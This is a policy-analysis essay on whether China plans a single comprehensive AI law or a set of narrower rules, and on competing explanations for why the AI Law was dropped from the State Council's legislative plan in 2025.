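The Chinese phrase for "comprehensive legislation" is *zonghexing lifa* (综合性立法). *Lifa* can mean lawmaking or the resulting legislation, and Chinese nouns do not usually show whether they are singular or plural, so the State Council may have meant one AI statute or a set of measures that together cover the field.

The phrase also doesn't specify the legal rank. At a press conference in May 2026, the vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, included in the government's recent *lifa* both 165 administrative regulations made or revised and 60 bills sent to the legislature, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). The phrase could therefore refer to a State Council regulation on AI as well as to a law.

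The regulatory news service MLex kept the ambiguity in *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) by referring to "comprehensive AI legislation". In the South China Morning Post's *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, Phoebe Zhang instead described a single law, writing that China had "confirmed for the first time" that it was drawing up a "comprehensive law" on AI. But the same newspaper had reported plans for a draft AI law in June 2023, and the State Council had listed one by name in 2023 and 2024. Only the word "comprehensive" and the detail around it were new in 2026. Zhang's claim that the authorities had never described their AI legislation in such detail was better supported. The article also reported that the NPC had listed AI legislation for review for the third year running. The number of years is correct, but the Standing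 Committee had promised a review only if circumstances allowed.

The phrase may refer to one law, because the State Council mentions comprehensive legislation separately from the legislation on data, computing power and particular uses. If "comprehensive" meant the whole collection, the separate items would already be part of it. But the State Council had twice used an unambiguous term, "draft Artificial Intelligence Law", and did not use it here. Its officials may have wanted to avoid committing to a single statute, or they may have been describing a policy goal in a preface, where nobody expects the title of a bill. On balance, the wording favours one general text with narrower ones around it, but not necessarily a general text that the legislature would pass.

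A few weeks earlier, an article by Wang Hongyu had hinted at the legislature's own thinking. Wang is a division chief in the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, whose legal staff work on bills. MLex, which reported on the article in *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026), saw new priorities in it but also continuity with earlier policy thinking. A "tailored approach" fits either reading, and a division chief's article does not commit the commission.

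### Statements since the 2026 plans

On 29 June Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for better rules on technology ethics, testing and certification, and for "holding the bottom line on AI safety". In *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), Trivium concluded that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". Testing and certification don't have to be a condition of release, since a government can recommend them or require them only for some products. But if Trivium is right and Beijing wants a permit for each release, it has a practical reason to want a text that ranks above ministry rules, because those rules cannot create a permit.

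The NDRC's 3 November promise of "foundational, comprehensive" legislation is the most explicit statement so far. Caixin identified the speaker as Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the commission's department for innovation and high-tech development. Wang also listed separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life of an AI system. The State Council's May plan has the same division, and the word "foundational" makes a single general law a little more likely. But Wang said the aim was to build the "four beams and eight pillars", a stock phrase for a main structure, of a system of AI laws and regulations, and several laws could together provide that structure.

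The officials' wording also grew firmer over the year. In March He Rong promised to speed up *research* on AI legislation (加快研究). In May Wu Zeng promised to speed up *researching and advancing* it (加快研究推进), and in November Wang spoke only of *advancing* it (加快推进). The three came from two ministries and spoke on different occasions, so the sequence may be partly chance. None named a bill or gave a date for one. Wang's statement came from the economic planners, but the legislature's committee had named the science ministry as the lead drafter. It is unclear whether that role has been reassigned.

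## Why the law has been slow: the explanations compared

The legislative plans show that the AI Law lost its place in May 2025, but not why. Outside analysts have offered two main explanations. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer connect the delay to the economy and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. Concordia AI, relying largely on the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, thinks Beijing is legislating in stages, with the general law last.

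### Sheehan's changing account

In July 2023 Sheehan expected China's narrow AI rules to lead to a "capstone" law. Chinese ministries had issued narrow internet rules through the 2000s and early 2010s, and the state then built the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 on them. Sheehan thought AI would follow the same course faster, with a draft possible in late 2023 or 2024 and six to eighteen months of revision after that. Even on the slowest version of that timetable, the law would have been finished by mid-2026, but no official draft had appeared by then. The precedent was sounder than the dates, because the internet rules had accumulated for over a decade before the 2017 law, while the first of the AI rules took effect only in March 2022.

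Two years later, Singer and Sheehan (2025) wrote in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that China had delayed the law amid a push for development and was adjusting its existing rules instead. By June 2026, Beijing had issued a series of narrow rules "instead of opting for" a comprehensive law like the EU's, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. The catchphrase for this approach, Sheehan wrote, was *xiao, kuai, ling* ("small, fast, flexible").

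This last position is the strongest claim, because a law can be late for years without anyone having decided against it. It appeared about three weeks after the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. But Sheehan was writing for Americans who feared that regulation would hand the lead to China, and probably meant to describe the previous four years, not to predict that no law would come.

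### The cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan's theory is that Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind and growth is weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and little regulation, led by the science ministry |
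| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States, perhaps ahead in places | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, led by the CAC |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softer final rules on generative AI; the NDRC gains influence |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak overall; venture funding for AI start-ups fell by almost half in early 2025 | Labelling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek |

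In their account, confidence in the second period fed a growing discussion of a national AI law, and loosening in the third period delayed the law. The NDRC's rise helps explain how worries about growth could affect rules that the CAC was writing. The NDRC's signature came second of seven on the final generative AI rules, after the CAC's, and the order of signatures is a rough measure of influence in Chinese government. The NDRC was also involved in efforts to have new regulations assessed for their effect on the economy, including business confidence.

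The dates of the listings fit Singer and Sheehan's theory badly. The State Council listed the draft AI Law in 2023 and again in 2024, both during the loosening period, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in the month of the first listing. It then removed the draft a few months after DeepSeek's success had restored the leadership's confidence. Singer and Sheehan could reply that bills take years to prepare, so a listing may reflect an earlier mood, and that ministries can stop working on a bill without taking it off the list. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test against the legislative plans.

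The growth figures also don't fully fit the theory. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and growth moved together until they diverged in 2025. Yet in their first period, growth was steady while leaders thought China was behind, and regulation was light. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was the slowest in the table, although the first binding AI rules came after the rebound. Four periods are too few to settle much, but technological confidence seems to be the better predictor. It would imply tighter control after 2025, even with a weak economy.

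Control has tightened. The rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026, and Trivium thought the State Council was preparing to require approval for new models. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The economy had not clearly recovered. An NDRC official, Zhou Hongwei, said it had trended upward in the first half of 2026, apart from a dip in April, but that difficulties remained, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. AI-related industries, meanwhile, were growing by more than 30%.

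At the same press conference, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up work on an AI law. The newspaper was paraphrasing, so "AI law" may be its shorthand for AI legislation in general, though MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) used the same term. Singer and Sheehan describe the NDRC as the ministry that restrained the CAC for the sake of growth. Yet by the second half of 2026 the NDRC was repeatedly promising faster AI legislation, which is odd if a national law mainly means more control.

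The cycle alone cannot predict whether economic weakness would delay the AI Law, because such a law could also promote the industry. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argued that China's generative AI rules and local AI legislation give the public little protection and serve largely to inform and coordinate the industry. The scholars' drafts of the AI Law also devoted whole chapters to promoting AI. A government worried about growth might want a law of that kind sooner.

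### A law in stages

Zhang Linghan attributes the delay to a change in the order of work. In two 2025 essays summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhang argued that legislative plans are not rigid and that AI requires changes across the legal system, which a single new law could not provide. Legislators could first add AI provisions to laws they were already revising. Regulators would meanwhile issue quick, targeted rules, and comprehensive legislation would follow eventually.

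Legislators have since made some progress on the existing laws. In October 2025 Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, said that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law would address the challenges AI creates online and promote AI's healthy development (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). The amended law has been in force since January 2026. According to Legal 500, its new article on AI sets no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

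The Road Traffic Safety Law is a more substantial case. Zhang had named its revision as a place to deal with assisted driving, and the draft that lawmakers considered in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. But Zhang was describing work already under way, so this was not a bold prediction. The revision is also unfinished, since it was not among the laws that Xinhua listed as adopted on 6 November.

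These amendments show that the early stages are happening, but they are weak evidence that a last stage will follow, because Beijing would also amend the traffic law for driverless cars if it had decided to rely permanently on narrow rules. Zhang has also been vague about what the last stage would be. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an article for foreign readers of China Daily, Zhang described the current approach as part of a transition toward a "more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework", which could mean several laws. The article also suggests that good governance may depend less on a unified design than on the ability to respond to risks as they emerge.

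A better reason to take the staged approach seriously is that an official described it before the State Council dropped the draft. Wang Hongyu, of the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office, did so at an internet law conference in Beijing in July 2024, according to a summary on Geopolitechs (2024), a blog on Chinese technology policy. Wang thought that too much concern for safety could make China lose its competitive position, and cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which restricted early motor vehicles, as a warning.

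Wang wanted officials and courts to begin by interpreting existing law flexibly, for example on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular applications, as China had done with connected vehicles. For urgent problems, Wang proposed amendments or "small, fast, and nimble" (小快灵) legislation. Sheehan later translated the same phrase as "small, fast, flexible", but presented the approach as a substitute for an AI law, whereas Wang was describing how to proceed toward one. Wang thought the general law should deal only with common and fundamental legal questions and leave different applications to their own rules.

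Events since then have followed Wang's order fairly well. The Supreme People's Court issued its opinion on AI disputes in September 2026, and a national bill now has a chapter on vehicles, Wang's example of a field for local experiments. The speech is still only one official's account. Geopolitechs called Wang the research office's director and argued that the commission must have approved the speech. MLex calls Wang a division chief there, which would give the speech less authority. But Wang's 2026 article in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society* built on the speech, so the position seems to have held after the draft was removed from the State Council's list.

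Geopolitechs concluded from the speech that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years. That forecast has held so far, and was much better than Sheehan's of a year earlier. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was more tentative. In a talk that October, *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) cited a speech by an unnamed senior official of the legislature, evidently Wang's, as a possible sign of an incremental approach. Ng also cited a Party resolution of July 2024 that called for oversight systems to keep AI safe. The official study materials on the resolution referred favourably to the EU's AI legislation. A reader in late 2024 therefore also had some reason to expect a broader law.

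Chinese experts also still disagree about whether to have the law at all. In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, called in the Party's legal newspaper for progress on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). In AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), Concordia AI described two state-media articles from April 2026 that took the opposite view. The articles held that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The first argument supports waiting, which fits Zhang's stages, but the second is an objection to the law itself and would apply equally in five years.

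### One broad law or many narrow rules

Sheehan calls the Chinese rules "vertical", because each covers one application or a group of related ones, and the EU AI Act "horizontal", because it is meant to cover them all. One argument for vertical rules is that regulators learn from them. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms in 2022, they understood so little of the technology that company representatives resorted to metaphors. Sheehan writes that after years of designing tests and reviewing the results, the officials know the technology much better, and enforcement has become quicker and more reasonable.

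Chinese regulators also leave much of the detail to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write. Before releasing a generative model, companies must ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and it must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". AI Safety in China followed the standards from draft to final version in April 2025. The standard-setters cut the required share of training examples that teach a model to avoid risky output from 30% to 3%, but added a minimum number for each risk. Officials could make a change of that size without amending the generative AI rules. The standards are formally only recommended, but companies must show that they meet them when they register a service.

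The EU and China both rely on technical standards, but the EU fixed its starting dates in legislation before the standards were ready and had to legislate again to move the dates. Chinese regulators, by contrast, have tended to write a rule, see how companies cope, and then adjust the standards or issue another rule.

None of this proves that narrow rules made Chinese AI successful, and Sheehan says regulation was not why China caught up with the United States. The testing requirements at first slowed the release of Chinese models. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Sheehan gives more weight to China's supply of researchers and the engineering resources of its large companies. China's experience shows that heavy regulation and rapid progress can coexist, but nobody can observe how the same companies would have done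 under a broad law.

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 endorses a similar method called "trigger-based regulation". A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explained that regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears, rather than trying to write comprehensive rules first.

Narrow rules also overlap. Sheehan reported in 2023 that some companies had made more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it, and that new rules issued to repair old ones could confuse companies. Regulators accepted these problems in order to keep up with the technology. The rules also leave gaps and rank low in the legal order. In a China Daily interview, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University pointed to gaps on the movement of data, intellectual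 property and legal liability. They proposed raising the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment to higher-level legislation "when appropriate", to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

Zhi and Dai support the present method of making specific rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. But their priorities for the next three to five years do not include a comprehensive law, so on that schedule the wait for one could last into the 2030s.

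A group at Nanjing University Law School proposed a compromise in April 2026. Its draft "basic law" is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for the CASS and Zhang drafts, and leaves most detail to lower-level rules. The lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier argued for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. AI Safety in China judged the draft much less comprehensive than the EU AI Act. Such a law would leave most of the narrow rules in place and give them the higher legal basis they lack. It also resembles what Wang Hongyu described in 2024, and the NDRC's word in November 2026, "foundational", would suit it.

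### What would separate the explanations

Rivalry between ministries is another possible cause of the delay. Sheehan predicted in 2023 that much of the "bureaucratic wrangling" over the AI Law would happen among the ministries below the State Council. Such rivalry would help explain why the science ministry's framework draft has produced no visible result and why the NDRC now speaks for the law. But Sheehan was making a forecast, and the later papers attribute the delay to economic worries and a preference for flexible rules. Because the drafting is not public, there is no direct evidence that rivalry delayed the law.

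Europe's part in the delay is also easy to exaggerate. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy analysts hoped to learn from the EU AI Act when they began work on their own rules, but it was moving too slowly to help them. Wang Hongyu compared the Chinese, American and European approaches at length in 2024 and warned against blindly following other countries. The EU postponed its high-risk duties in 2026, a year after the State Council removed the draft AI Law from its list, so the postponement cannot have caused the removal, though it may since have helped the Chinese scholars who think a broad law would be too rigid.

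Most of these explanations can be true together. Fear of falling behind the United States could have persuaded officials to legislate in stages, and quarrels among ministries could have slowed every stage. The explanations conflict mainly over whether a general law is still the goal. Caixin reported that on 3 November the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng promised "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and said the government would systematically sum up China's experience of governing AI. One would expect that near the end of a staged process. But Wang described the general legislation and the specific laws on data, computing power and algorithms as parallel tasks, so the general law would not necessarily wait for the others.

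The order in which bills reach the legislature would be the most useful evidence. A general AI bill that arrived after the main specific laws, while the economy was still weak, would support Zhang Linghan's account. One that arrived soon after a strong recovery, before the specific laws were finished, would better fit Singer and Sheehan's cycle. If the specific laws pass and growth recovers, but the State Council still lists no general AI bill, then Sheehan's June 2026 wording will have been right in the strong sense that China chose narrow rules instead of a general law.
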